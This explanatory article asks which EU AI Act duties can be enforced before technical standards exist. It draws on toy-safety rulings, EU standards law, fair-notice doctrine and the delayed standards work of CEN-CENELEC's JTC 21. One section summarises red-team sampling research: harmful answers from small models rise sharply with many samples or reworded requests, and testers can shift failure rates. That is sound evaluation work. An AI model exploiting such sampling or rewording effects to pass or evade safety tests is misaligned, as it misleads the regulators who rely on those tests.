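# Which AI safety obligations can be enforced before technical standards exist

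## What a technical standard does in a safety law

A technical standard is a published document, agreed in a standards body, that specifies how to build, manage or test something. Legislators rely on standards because a safety law usually states a goal without giving measurements, for instance that a toy must not choke a small child or that an AI system must be accurate enough for its purpose. Specialists supply the measurements later, in the standard. Most of the standards for the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI according to the risk it poses, are late, so authorities and companies have to work out which duties can be enforced without them. Toy safety faced the same problem decades ago with much simpler objects, which makes it a useful example of what a standard adds to a law and what a regulator can do with the law alone.

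### The small-parts cylinder

In the United States, the Federal Hazardous Substances Act allows a regulator to ban a toy that presents "an unreasonable risk of personal injury or illness" in normal use or under foreseeable damage and abuse. The act lists parts that a child might inhale or swallow among the possible causes, but it does not specify how small such parts have to be.

For some years, regulators acted against small parts in toys without a set size limit. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which took over toy safety in 1973, described this history in the Federal Register (1979) when it published its small-parts rule. Its predecessor, the Food and Drug Administration, had issued two rules in 1970 against particular hazards, such as noisemaking pieces in rattles, and the two agencies used those rules to take many actions against individual toys with loose small objects.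 An obvious danger, such as a pellet falling out of a baby's rattle, could be recognized without measurement. But the agencies had to argue the risk in each case separately, could not tell every toymaker in advance which toys would be judged unsafe, and had no way to make two laboratories agree on a borderline toy.

The 1979 rule replaced that argument with a test that uses a hollow, truncated cylinder, 1.25 inches wide and 2.25 inches long. According to CPSC's *Small Parts and Choking Hazard Labeling FAQs*, the cylinder approximates the fully expanded throat of a child under three. A toy fails if it fits entirely inside. If it doesn't fit, the tester puts it through "use and abuse" procedures that imitate how a small child treats a toy, then tests it again, along with any pieces that have come off. The toy is banned if it or any of those pieces fits entirely inside the cylinder.

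The toy industry had proposed two devices, a sphere for small balls and a narrow tube for things like pins, and the Food and Drug Administration merged them into a cylinder. A committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended its width. Its length was based on injury data, since most of the objects that had hurt children under three were shorter than that. There were too few measurements of children's throats to settle the dimensions, so CPSC staff checked the cylinder against objects known to have choked children and found that it caught the vast majority. They also tried a gauge already in use for rattles, which caught many of the same objects but also many products that had hurt nobody and that the staff did not consider hazardous. A test method therefore includes a decision about how many harmless products to ban in order to catch the harmful ones, and somebody has to make that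 decision before a laboratory can apply the test.

A test method that a regulator devises alone and uses without telling anyone may not survive a lawsuit. In *Clever Idea Co., Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Com'n* (1974), two makers of party horns asked a federal district court in New York to stop the CPSC from banning their plastic mouthpieces. The agency had used a "bite test", in which a machine squeezed the mouthpieces between metal strips with a force that rose to 100 pounds and stayed there for ten seconds. It had published the test as a proposal but never adopted it, and had not told the manufacturers that the test was in use. The CPSC argued that it could prove the hazard with any evidence it had. The judge thought the agency probably had to take public comment and adopt the test first. The judge also doubted that the machine reproduced a child's bite, because the anthropologist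 whose measurements it was based on had recorded children biting for a fraction of a second, and teeth do not close like flat metal strips. The court blocked the ban even though some newer mouthpieces had given way at only 10 to 33 pounds.

The order was a preliminary injunction, which protects a party until trial. It depended heavily on American rules for how agencies make regulations, and partly on the facts. The two companies had sold more than sixty million mouthpieces without one recorded complaint, and an agency with records of injured children would have had a stronger case. When the CPSC wrote its small-parts rule five years later, it adopted the other use-and-abuse procedures but left out the bite test.

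In *Toy Manufacturers of America, Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the 1979 rule that included the cylinder test. The toymakers disputed the agency's powers and which toys count as intended for children under three, but not the testing procedures, most of which matched the industry's own voluntary standard. The court considered small parts well suited to "carefully defined, objective, and standardized testing procedures", and held that the agency could treat any toy that failed as banned without making a new rule for it. A manufacturer who disagreed could still go to court over whether the rule covered the toy and whether the toy had failed.

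The CPSC later learned of six deaths from items that had passed the small-parts test, four of them involving small toy figures of people. It kept the test cylinder unchanged and told its staff to look for a separate way to address round-ended toys. *Choking Hazards* (2021), an article in a lawyers' journal, reports that researchers examined more than 300 products recalled for choking risks between 2003 and 2014 and found that about 17 percent had passed the cylinder test. Passing the test therefore did not protect those products from recall.

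### How the European Union divides the work

The American cylinder is mandatory for toymakers because it is part of the regulation itself, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Size requirements and test procedure*. In Europe, a similar cylinder appears in EN 71-1, a standard on the mechanical and physical properties of toys, according to Compliance Gate's *Small Parts Regulations and Warnings in the European Union*. European law bars small parts from toys for children under 36 months, and the standard gives the test for finding them. This split between law and standard is deliberate and comes from the EU's New Approach, which a case note, *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, dates to 1985. Under this approach, legislators regulate only the "essential requirements" of a product and leave the technical detail to private standards bodies.

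The law is written before the technical standards. The Toy Safety Directive (European Union, 2009), for example, set requirements for properties such as flammability and chemical composition, and left the technical details to the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC). *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) will replace the directive after a transition period.

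Next, the European Commission, the EU's executive, sends the standards bodies a formal request. A request can be quite specific. In a 1998 request on the crushed stone that builders use, the Commission told CEN that each characteristic of the product should in general have only one test method. For the AI Act, the Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

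CEN and CENELEC then write the documents. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, was established in 2021. Its experts come from industry, research and civil society, and apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as advisers but do not draft the documents.

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the standard is finished, the Commission assesses whether it reflects the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, meaning the law assumes that whoever follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. According to the Commission, the presumption puts the burden on public authorities "to disprove conformity". An annex shows which clause of the standard corresponds to which requirement of the law, so a company can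 see which requirements the presumption does not cover.

Other technical documents may be useful without giving a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, gives none because its aims and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires. A planned guide to the whole set of AI standards will not give one either. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the guide as purely informative.

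Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting for compliance* (2025), a set of slides for people who write toy standards, states, "Standards are not mandatory in the EU!" A company may design its own tests and make its own case that the product is safe, but it must meet the essential requirement from the day the law applies, whether or not a standard exists. If the drafting stalls, companies and authorities lose a convenient way of showing whether a company complies. The duty still applies unless legislators postpone it, as they did with part of the AI Act. The Act also lets the Commission fill a gap with its own technical rules, called common specifications.

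### Who checks a product before sale

Conformity assessment is the check that a product meets the law before it goes on sale. In the simplest version, the maker does this itself by testing the product, assembling the technical documentation, signing a declaration of conformity and affixing the CE mark. For toys, the new regulation will replace the paper declaration with a digital product passport, which authorities can open through a code on the toy, according to Product Compliance Institute's *New EU Toy Safety Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 published* (2025). In the stricter version, an outside organisation examines the product or the maker's quality system. An organisation that a member state has officially designated for this work is called a notified body. Most notified bodies are private testing or certification firms, and the maker pays them.

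Standards help to decide whether a maker can check its own product or needs an outside body to do it. Under the Toy Safety Directive, a maker that has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements may check its own toy. If no such standard exists, or the maker has not followed it in full, an outside assessor called a notified body must examine a sample. The AI Act has a similar rule for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. A developer can choose to assess its own system if it has applied the harmonised standards or common specifications, and otherwise must use a notified body. Developers of most other systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring, assess their own systems whether or not they have applied standards. When AI is a safety part of a product that already needs an outside check, such as many medical devices, the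 check generally follows that product's own law.

Without a standard, a product still has a legal route to market, but someone different may have to check it. A notified body with no agreed method has to decide for itself what to measure and what result is good enough, and another may decide differently.

### Two rulings on the status of harmonised standards

Standards are voluntary documents from private bodies, so it is not obvious whether they are law. The European Court of Justice considered this question in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). The builder had laid the floors of a Dublin youth centre on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. Cracks appeared, the building became unusable, and repairs cost €1.5 million. An Irish court blamed pyrite, a sulphur-bearing mineral. Based on tests of stone taken from the building, it found that the stone did not meet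 the sulphur requirements of the relevant harmonised standard. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked whether a breach of the standard could be proved only with the standard's own test method, used when the stone was made or delivered.

The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has cited it, because the standard determines whether the presumption of conformity applies. The Court can therefore interpret it. This status also prevents member states from imposing extra requirements before they let a product that meets the standard circulate. The Court noted that a manufacturer may still prove compliance with the essential requirements by other means, and it held that the standard did not bind the Irish court on how or when to test the stone.

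That last holding gives only limited support for enforcing a duty without an agreed method, because the dispute was over a sales contract. The European Court of Justice reasoned that the construction directive dealt only with access to the market and left the rules of evidence in contract cases to national law. The presumption does operate in decisions about market access, so an authority that wants to take a product off the market cannot simply rely on that holding. The standard for Irish Asphalt's stone also set a sulphur limit, so the court had a figure to compare the later tests with, even though they departed from the prescribed method.

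The second case concerned who may read the standards. Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, two non-profit organisations, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) maintains that the standards remain under copyright. The legal scholar Olia Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money*, reads the judgment as requiring free access because the standards are part of EU law. The disagreement matters a great deal to bodies that earn part of their income from selling standards, but less for enforcement, because neither ruling obliges a company to follow a standard.

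### The AI Act's groups of duties

The AI Act applies this product-safety model to only part of what it regulates. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or model and put it on the market, from deployers, who use a system professionally, and it sorts their duties into four main groups. The first group bans some practices outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The second requires transparency, so that people know, for instance, when they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake. The third and heaviest group covers high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in categories such as hiring, credit scoring or safety parts of products. The harmonised standards that the Commission requested are for this group. National market surveillance authorities, the agencies that police products on sale, enforce most of the duties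 in these three groups, though financial supervisors and data protection authorities enforce the high-risk duties in some fields. The fourth group covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. Their providers must document them and publish a summary of the training data, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to the public or the economy. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, which can also supervise systems that a provider builds on its own model.

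## What an authority must prove, and which steps need a test method

An authority that acts against a company must prove several things in turn, and the company can contest each of them. A test method is an agreed procedure that specifies what to measure, how, on what sample, and what result counts as a pass. Without one, the authority can prove only some of these things.

### Six steps in an enforcement case

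Suppose that a law requires software that ranks job applicants to be accurate enough for its purpose, and that an authority suspects one product of falling short. The case has six steps:

1. The authority shows that the duty covers this company, for example because the company developed the software and sells it for hiring.
2. It establishes a fact. It might obtain a thousand rankings that the software produced, with proof of where they came from.
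3. It measures the fact, by turning the rankings into a figure such as the share of suitable applicants whom the software rejected.
4. It shows that the figure crosses the line between acceptable and unacceptable.
5. It shows that the company had fair warning of what the law demanded.
6. It chooses a sanction, such as an order to correct the product or a fine, that fits the seriousness of the breach.

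A missing test method matters most when the authority has to measure something and compare the result with a threshold. Two experts can calculate different error rates from the same thousand rankings of job applicants if one counts applicants as suitable when an interviewer liked them and the other when they later did well in the job. Even if everyone accepts that the error rate is 12 percent, the authority still has to justify calling that too high. Without a test method, it is also harder to prove that the company had fair warning, because the company can reply that nobody could have known how the authority would measure its product. The seriousness of the breach is harder to judge too.

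An authority can usually establish whether a duty covers a company by reading the law and the company's contracts. It needs a measurement when the law defines who is covered by a quantity. Hoechst Celanese, a chemical company, never had more than 1,000 megagrams of benzene a year at its Celriver plant, and believed that this exempted the plant from an American regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted the same benzene again each time it cycled through the plant, and concluded that the regulation applied.

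An authority can prove a breach of many duties without measuring anything. If the law requires a chatbot to tell people that it is a machine, and the chatbot tells an inspector that it is human, the saved conversation is sufficient proof.

### Observable, record and method-dependent duties

Safety duties therefore differ in the evidence an authority needs. A duty is observable if an authority can show a breach from what a system or company visibly did, as with the chatbot's duty to identify itself. The inspector has to save the conversation, record which version of the product was running and rule out tampering, but doesn't need a laboratory.

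A record duty is a duty to write, keep, publish or report something. If the document is missing or late, the authority needs to show little more than that the company did not produce it by the due date. Proving that a document is false takes other evidence, and arguing that it lacks sufficient detail takes judgment, so record duties are easiest to enforce against companies that have produced nothing.

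A method-dependent duty is one whose breach an authority can normally show only with a test method that both sides accept. A duty to be "accurate enough" is an example. But some products fail on any sensible measure, so an authority can show the breach without an agreed method. Hiring software that ranks the same applicant first on Monday and last on Tuesday, with no change in the application, fails as obviously as a baby's rattle whose pellet falls out.

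One article of a law can contain more than one kind of duty. If a company must test its system for bias, keep the results and reduce the bias to an acceptable level, an authority can act on missing results before anyone agrees on what level is acceptable. A duty can also become easier to enforce, as the duty to keep small parts out of toys did once the CPSC had a cylinder for testing their size.

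### Rules on technology, performance and management

Legislators have some choice in what kind of evidence a law demands. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted safety rules by the stage of a company's work at which government intervenes. A technology rule prescribes equipment or working steps. A performance rule prescribes a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the company decide how to achieve it. A management rule requires the company to plan, which includes identifying hazards, deciding how to control them and correcting what goes wrong.

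Performance rules let companies find the cheapest solution, but they work only if government can afford to measure the result. An approximate measure may be enough. Coglianese and Lazer note that an authority can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from the inputs to a process, without installing a detector. Technology rules don't require measuring results, but they suit industries where companies work in similar ways and the technology is stable. Where results are hard to measure and companies differ greatly, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management rules.

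They were writing about food, chemicals and pollution, but that last description also fits AI well. Developers build very different systems, change them often and have trouble measuring the harm those systems might do. The AI Act uses management rules for part of the problem, such as the requirement that providers of high-risk systems run a risk management system. Its accuracy requirement is a performance rule, so it depends heavily on having a way to measure accuracy.

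Food safety shows how a management rule changes what an authority must prove. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, a practice known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors to identify the points in their process where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point and keep extensive records. Inspectors may review the plan and the records, and may take samples. If a processor sets a maximum temperature for its cold room and then logs a week of temperatures above it, the company has supplied both the limit and the measurements, and can hardly claim that it had no warning.

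The weakness is that the company may choose a lenient limit. An authority that objects has to argue that the plan was inadequate, and Coglianese and Lazer concede that "good management" is ambiguous. Some laws do not require a company to do what it planned. A Massachusetts law required large users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less and to have an authorised planner certify them, but not to carry them out. Under that law, the state could act against a company that had no plan, but not against one that wrote a good plan and did not carry it out.

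### Precise rules and open-worded duties

Lawmakers also choose when to settle what a duty means. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) calls a law a "rule" if its content is settled before people act, and a "standard" if a court or agency supplies the content afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write than standards but less to interpret and apply, so writing a precise rule is most worthwhile where the same situation comes up often. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates this timing from the amount of detail in a law, since lawmakers can fix either a crude distinction or a very fine one in advance.

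"Open-worded duty" is a safer name for what Kaplow calls a "standard", because the word has other meanings. A technical standard is in one respect close to the opposite of Kaplow's. It supplies measurements before anyone acts, so it does for an open-worded duty much of what Kaplow's "rule" would do. Coglianese and Lazer use the word in a third sense, since their "performance standards" are binding law.

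If the technical standard is late, an authority or a court can still decide what an open-ended duty requires in a particular case. But the company may first learn the answer when somebody accuses it of a breach.

### Fair notice and foreseeable penalties

American courts limit this practice through the doctrine of fair notice. In *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed a $25,000 fine over the disposal of old electrical transformers that contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. The regulation required companies to flush the transformers with solvent and then burn the solvent. General Electric distilled the used solvent first, which let it reuse most of the liquid, and burned the contaminated remainder. The EPA considered the distilling a violation.

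The court accepted the EPA's reading of the regulation as permissible but cancelled the fine, because a company reading the regulation and the agency's public statements in good faith could not have identified that reading with "ascertainable certainty". Parts of the agency had themselves disagreed about what the regulation meant. The regulation stayed in force, and the EPA could apply its reading from then on. The court also explained that an agency can give notice by telling a company directly, before the violation occurs, what it must do.

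Unclear wording can hinder enforcement in ways that don't appear in court judgments. Mintz (2016), a law professor who studied the EPA's shrinking budget, argued that ambiguous regulations can prevent enforcement altogether or weaken the agency's staff in settlement negotiations. A company that expects to win by arguing that it lacked fair notice has little reason to settle on the agency's terms.

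Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights similarly requires the law to define offences and penalties clearly. It can apply to a fine that national law does not call criminal, if the nature of the offence or the severity of the fine makes it criminal in substance. In January 2026, the European Court of Justice applied Article 49 to a Slovak law on companies that do business with the public sector (extracts appear in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-590/24 / Judgment*, 2026). The law required the person who entered such a company in an official register to be impartial, and a breach could lead to a fine. It gave personal and financial ties as examples of a problem, but no further criteria.

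The Court held that a duty worded in this way can carry a fine if those affected can work out from the text, and from how courts ordinarily interpret it, what would make them liable. A provision may have "grey areas at the fringes" if it is clear in the large majority of cases. The Court left the final check to the Slovak judges. But it objected to a fine that automatically equalled the company's economic benefit, because the authority could not take the circumstances of the breach into account.

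Courts may also clarify an offence gradually through case law. The principle of clear penalties allows this if the result is reasonably foreseeable, as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-591/16 P / Judgment* (2021) records. In that case, the European Commission had fined the drug company Lundbeck under competition law for patent settlements with producers of cheaper copies of its antidepressant. Penalties for such agreements were new, but the Court of Justice dismissed Lundbeck's appeal.

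An open-worded duty is therefore enforceable, and fair notice mainly protects companies in unclear cases. The Slovak courts could draw on existing case law about the impartiality of judges. There is no similar body of decisions on how accurate hiring software should be, so many more cases may be unclear, and fair notice may protect more companies. An authority can partly solve this problem by ordering a correction first and fining the company only if it ignores the order. The order gives the company warning, but the authority must still prove that the product breaches the law.

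### Counting users without an agreed method

Two disputes over the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, show how courts respond when a law depends on a number but the method for calculating it is missing. The act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU. The Commission included the online fashion shop Zalando in this group. Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, and only people exposed to the outside sellers' information count as users of the platform. Zalando estimated that it had around 30 million such users, based on the value of outside sellers' sales. The Commission counted all of the shop's users, more than 83 million.

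The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, sided with the Commission. It held that Zalando could not tell which of its users had seen the outside sellers' information, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation*, 2025). The court also rejected the argument that the rules were too uncertain. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and complained that the lack of a common counting method led to "uneven application of the law".

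A week later the Commission lost a case even though it had a method. It needed user numbers to divide the cost of supervision among the large platforms, but the platforms counted users in different ways and some claimed confidentiality. The Commission therefore took data from two outside firms, applied one method to every platform and attached that method to each fee decision. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union found good reasons for a common method but held that the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act. This is a form of secondary legislation that requires consultation with national experts and gives the European Parliament and the Council a chance to object. The Court of Justice of the European Union reported that the judges annulled the fee decisions for TikTok and Meta but kept them in effect provisionally.

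Neither case concerned a penalty, and courts may be stricter when one is at stake. Still, the Zalando ruling lets authorities proceed without an agreed method when the company controls the data and cannot produce the figure that would support its position. AI providers often control this kind of data, such as logs of how people use their systems. In the TikTok ruling, as in the American decision on the party horns, an authority with a sensible method lost because it had skipped the procedure for adopting one.

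### What repeated tries can prove

Many AI systems can answer the same question differently each time, so an authority that tests one has to decide how many times to ask each question. If the law forbids an output outright, a single example proves the breach. The authority should check that the example is genuine and try to reproduce it, but it doesn't need to know how common the output is.

Finding the example may take many tries. If a forbidden output appears with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an output that appears once in 1,000 tries, about 3,000 tries give a 95 percent chance of seeing it. For one that appears once in 100, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) puts the number at 299.

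A clean result supports a much weaker conclusion. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the formula for the highest rate that remains plausible after *n* tries without an event. At the usual 95 percent confidence, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean tries, the limit is just under 1 percent, because a true rate of 1 percent or more would produce 300 clean tries in a row less than 5 percent of the time.

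| Independent tries | Chance of seeing an output that appears once in 1,000 tries | Highest plausible rate if no failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.03% |

A service that answers a million requests a day could pass a test of 300 tries and still fail almost 10,000 times a day. Medical researchers know this problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment does not cause a suspected side effect. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that people often send an AI model many orders of magnitude more queries after release than its testers did before.

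Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a short test can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they drew 10,000 varied answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Another model judged the answers, and with so many to judge, even rare errors could inflate these shares, so an authority would want a person to read any answer it relied on. Reading a few suspicious answers is still easier than proving that no others exist.

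Observation is therefore far better for proving breaches than for proving safety. This suits an authority policing products already on sale, which only has to find a failure. It helps much less when a company or notified body must show that a product is safe before it is sold, and the lack of a test method matters most at that stage.

### When the law sets a rate

If the law tolerates some failures and limits how often they happen, a single failure no longer proves a breach. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and an authority makes 300 independent tries. A system exactly at the limit would fail three times on average, and could easily fail five or six times by chance. To show, with the usual 5 percent risk of error, that the rate is above the limit, the authority needs at least seven failures. The company can show with the same confidence that the rate is below the limit only if there are zero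 failures. One to six failures would be inconclusive. With 3,000 tries, the inconclusive range shrinks to failure rates between about 0.7 and 1.3 percent.

A failure can even count in the company's favour. Kaur, who works at a security firm, compared two possible failure rates, 1 percent and 0.5 percent, in a test of 520 prompts. By Kaur's formulas, getting no harmful answers is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Getting one is still about 7 times as likely at the lower rate, because a system that fails 1 percent of the time should have produced around five. When failures are rarer, the same test provides very little evidence. With rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, getting no harmful answers is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, and getting one is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate.

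These calculations assume that both sides agree on what counts as a try and what counts as a failure. Kaur stresses that a failure rate depends on the prompts, the scoring and the sampling method as well as on the model, so a tester can change the rate without changing the model. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Two of their models also swapped places in the safety ranking once they drew more than 1,000 answers per request. A company and an authority could therefore each run an honest test and reach opposite conclusions, and they could also disagree about which measure of accuracy or bias to use.

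Drug regulators have dealt with part of this problem by prescribing the calculation. Some side effects do not appear in trials and are found only after the drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells companies to estimate the frequency of such a side effect by dividing 3 by the number of patients studied, and advises against estimating it from the reports that doctors and patients send in. The rule can make a side effect look more common than it is, but every company knows in advance which figure the regulator will expect.

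Better testing can reduce the number of tries. Kaur gives the example of a team of skilled attackers who would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and only 10 percent of safe ones. One failed attack by this team is nine times as likely if the model is safe than if it is unsafe. That is stronger evidence than hundreds of routine prompts can provide about a rare failure. But if the attackers would succeed just as often against safe models, their failure is no evidence that a model is safe. Before an authority can rely on such a team, somebody has to measure how often it succeeds against models already known to be safe or unsafe.

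## How the AI Act's standards fell behind and which duties were postponed

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU were still negotiating the AI Act, which did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024. Starting early made sense because the duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and companies would need time to adapt their products to the standards. But the drafting committee had to begin with a legal text that could still change.

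CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that referred to the finished law and gave them until August, which they also missed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, lists both missed deadlines.

### Why the drafting took so long

In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They used a checklist meant for standards about to be cited in the Official Journal. It requires, among other things, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. The officials found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission described this review a year later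 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The committee also had to write its own standard on quality management, because the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, did not fit the Act. The number of participants probably slowed the work too. CEN and CENELEC describe JTC 21, their AI committee, as having the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation. Wide participation brings in more knowledge, but it makes it harder to reach the consensus that the method requires. The subject is also harder than most. CPSC staff could test the size of their small-parts cylinder on objects that had choked children, while people who write a standard for hiring software or credit scoring have much less to check their choices against. It is hard to say how many months each difficulty added.

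### The shortened procedure of October 2025

A working group normally drafts a European standard, which then goes to a public enquiry, where national standards bodies and other interested parties comment on it. The committee revises the draft in response, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote.

At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC shortened this route for the AI standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, it would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. The boards hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

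The shortcut can leave known weaknesses in a published standard. Suppose a consumer group points out during the enquiry that a test for bias misses a common kind of discrimination, but the national bodies approve the draft anyway. CEN and CENELEC can then publish the standard without fixing the test. If the Commission cites that version, companies that follow it get the presumption of conformity until a better one replaces it. A small drafting group also gives more influence to experts who can afford to attend regularly, many of whom probably work for large organisations.

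CEN and CENELEC answered that the working groups would still see each draft and could comment before the enquiry, which would remain open to everyone. They called the measure "exceptional and temporary". This is a fair answer to the worry that outsiders would be shut out, but a weaker one on influence, because a comment is worth less if it cannot change the text before publication. The main safeguard against a bad standard is then the Commission's review before citing it.

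### The first finished standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard for the Act, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a public database of digital regulation (*CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*). The Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard took effect on 14 October 2026, after the decision appeared in the Official Journal (*CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

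EN 18286 covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and maintains its products. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have such procedures. The standard gives companies a framework for governance and documentation, and gives an authority something to compare a company's procedures with. It doesn't provide a way to measure how well the product works, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything". A company could follow EN 18286, keep perfect records of how it tested its hiring software, and still sell software that rejects too many suitable applicants.

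It makes sense that the management standard came first, because a committee can agree that a company must choose a measure of accuracy, write it down and act on the results without agreeing on the measure itself. The standard also arrived well before the duty it supports, because legislators postponed Article 17. Companies can use EN 18286 to prepare, but no authority can yet penalise them for lacking the quality management system that Article 17 requires.

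The other standards requested for the Act were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament. Once they are finished, the Commission must assess and cite each one, which took about three months for EN 18286. At that pace, a standard finished at the end of December 2026 would take effect around the end of March 2027, eight months before the first high-risk duties apply. A standard with many contested tests could easily take longer to assess.

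### The Ombudsman's inquiry into how the standards are made

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that the AI standards would have legal effects and affect fundamental rights, so the public should know who was writing them and on whose behalf. It also wanted the Commission to ensure a better balance of interests on the committee and to have the minutes published.

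Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission disagreed about who sits on JTC 21. The Observatory counted 143 members, of whom 55 percent represented companies or consultancies and 9 percent civil society, as Euronews reported in January 2025. The Commission cited a questionnaire, launched by the committee's inclusiveness group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may have sorted people differently, since a self-employed consultant could be counted as "independent" in one and as industry in the other. Outsiders have no good way to check, because the committee's membership list does not show the experts' employers and the Commission said that it held no official statistics.

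The Commission defended industry's role in standard-setting, arguing that companies have the expertise needed to turn legal requirements into technical ones and are the main users of the resulting standards. It also noted that Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

The Commission argued that the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on public access to harmonised standards did not cover drafts, agendas or minutes, because a draft does not form part of EU law until it is cited. It also argued that releasing these documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In an April 2026 letter, included in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*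 (2026), she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process. She asked the Commission to meet her staff to discuss what legal means it had to require more openness.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. She credited the Commission with concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, a meaningful review of the standards before approval, and work to bring in more civil society groups, according to the summary of her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and suggested several ways to do so.

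The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether companies have too much influence on the committee. Their influence matters for enforcement because, if a cited standard contains a weak test, an authority has to disprove conformity for each company that passes it. Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. Minutes showing why the committee chose the test would make it easier to object.

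### The Commission's proposal to link the dates to the standards

By autumn 2025, it was clear that the high-risk duties would start in August 2026 without most of their standards. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the high-risk duties to a further decision.

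The Commission would have to decide that companies had adequate support for complying, such as standards, common specifications or guidelines. The duties would start six months after that decision for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and twelve months after it for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Without a timely decision, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for the products.

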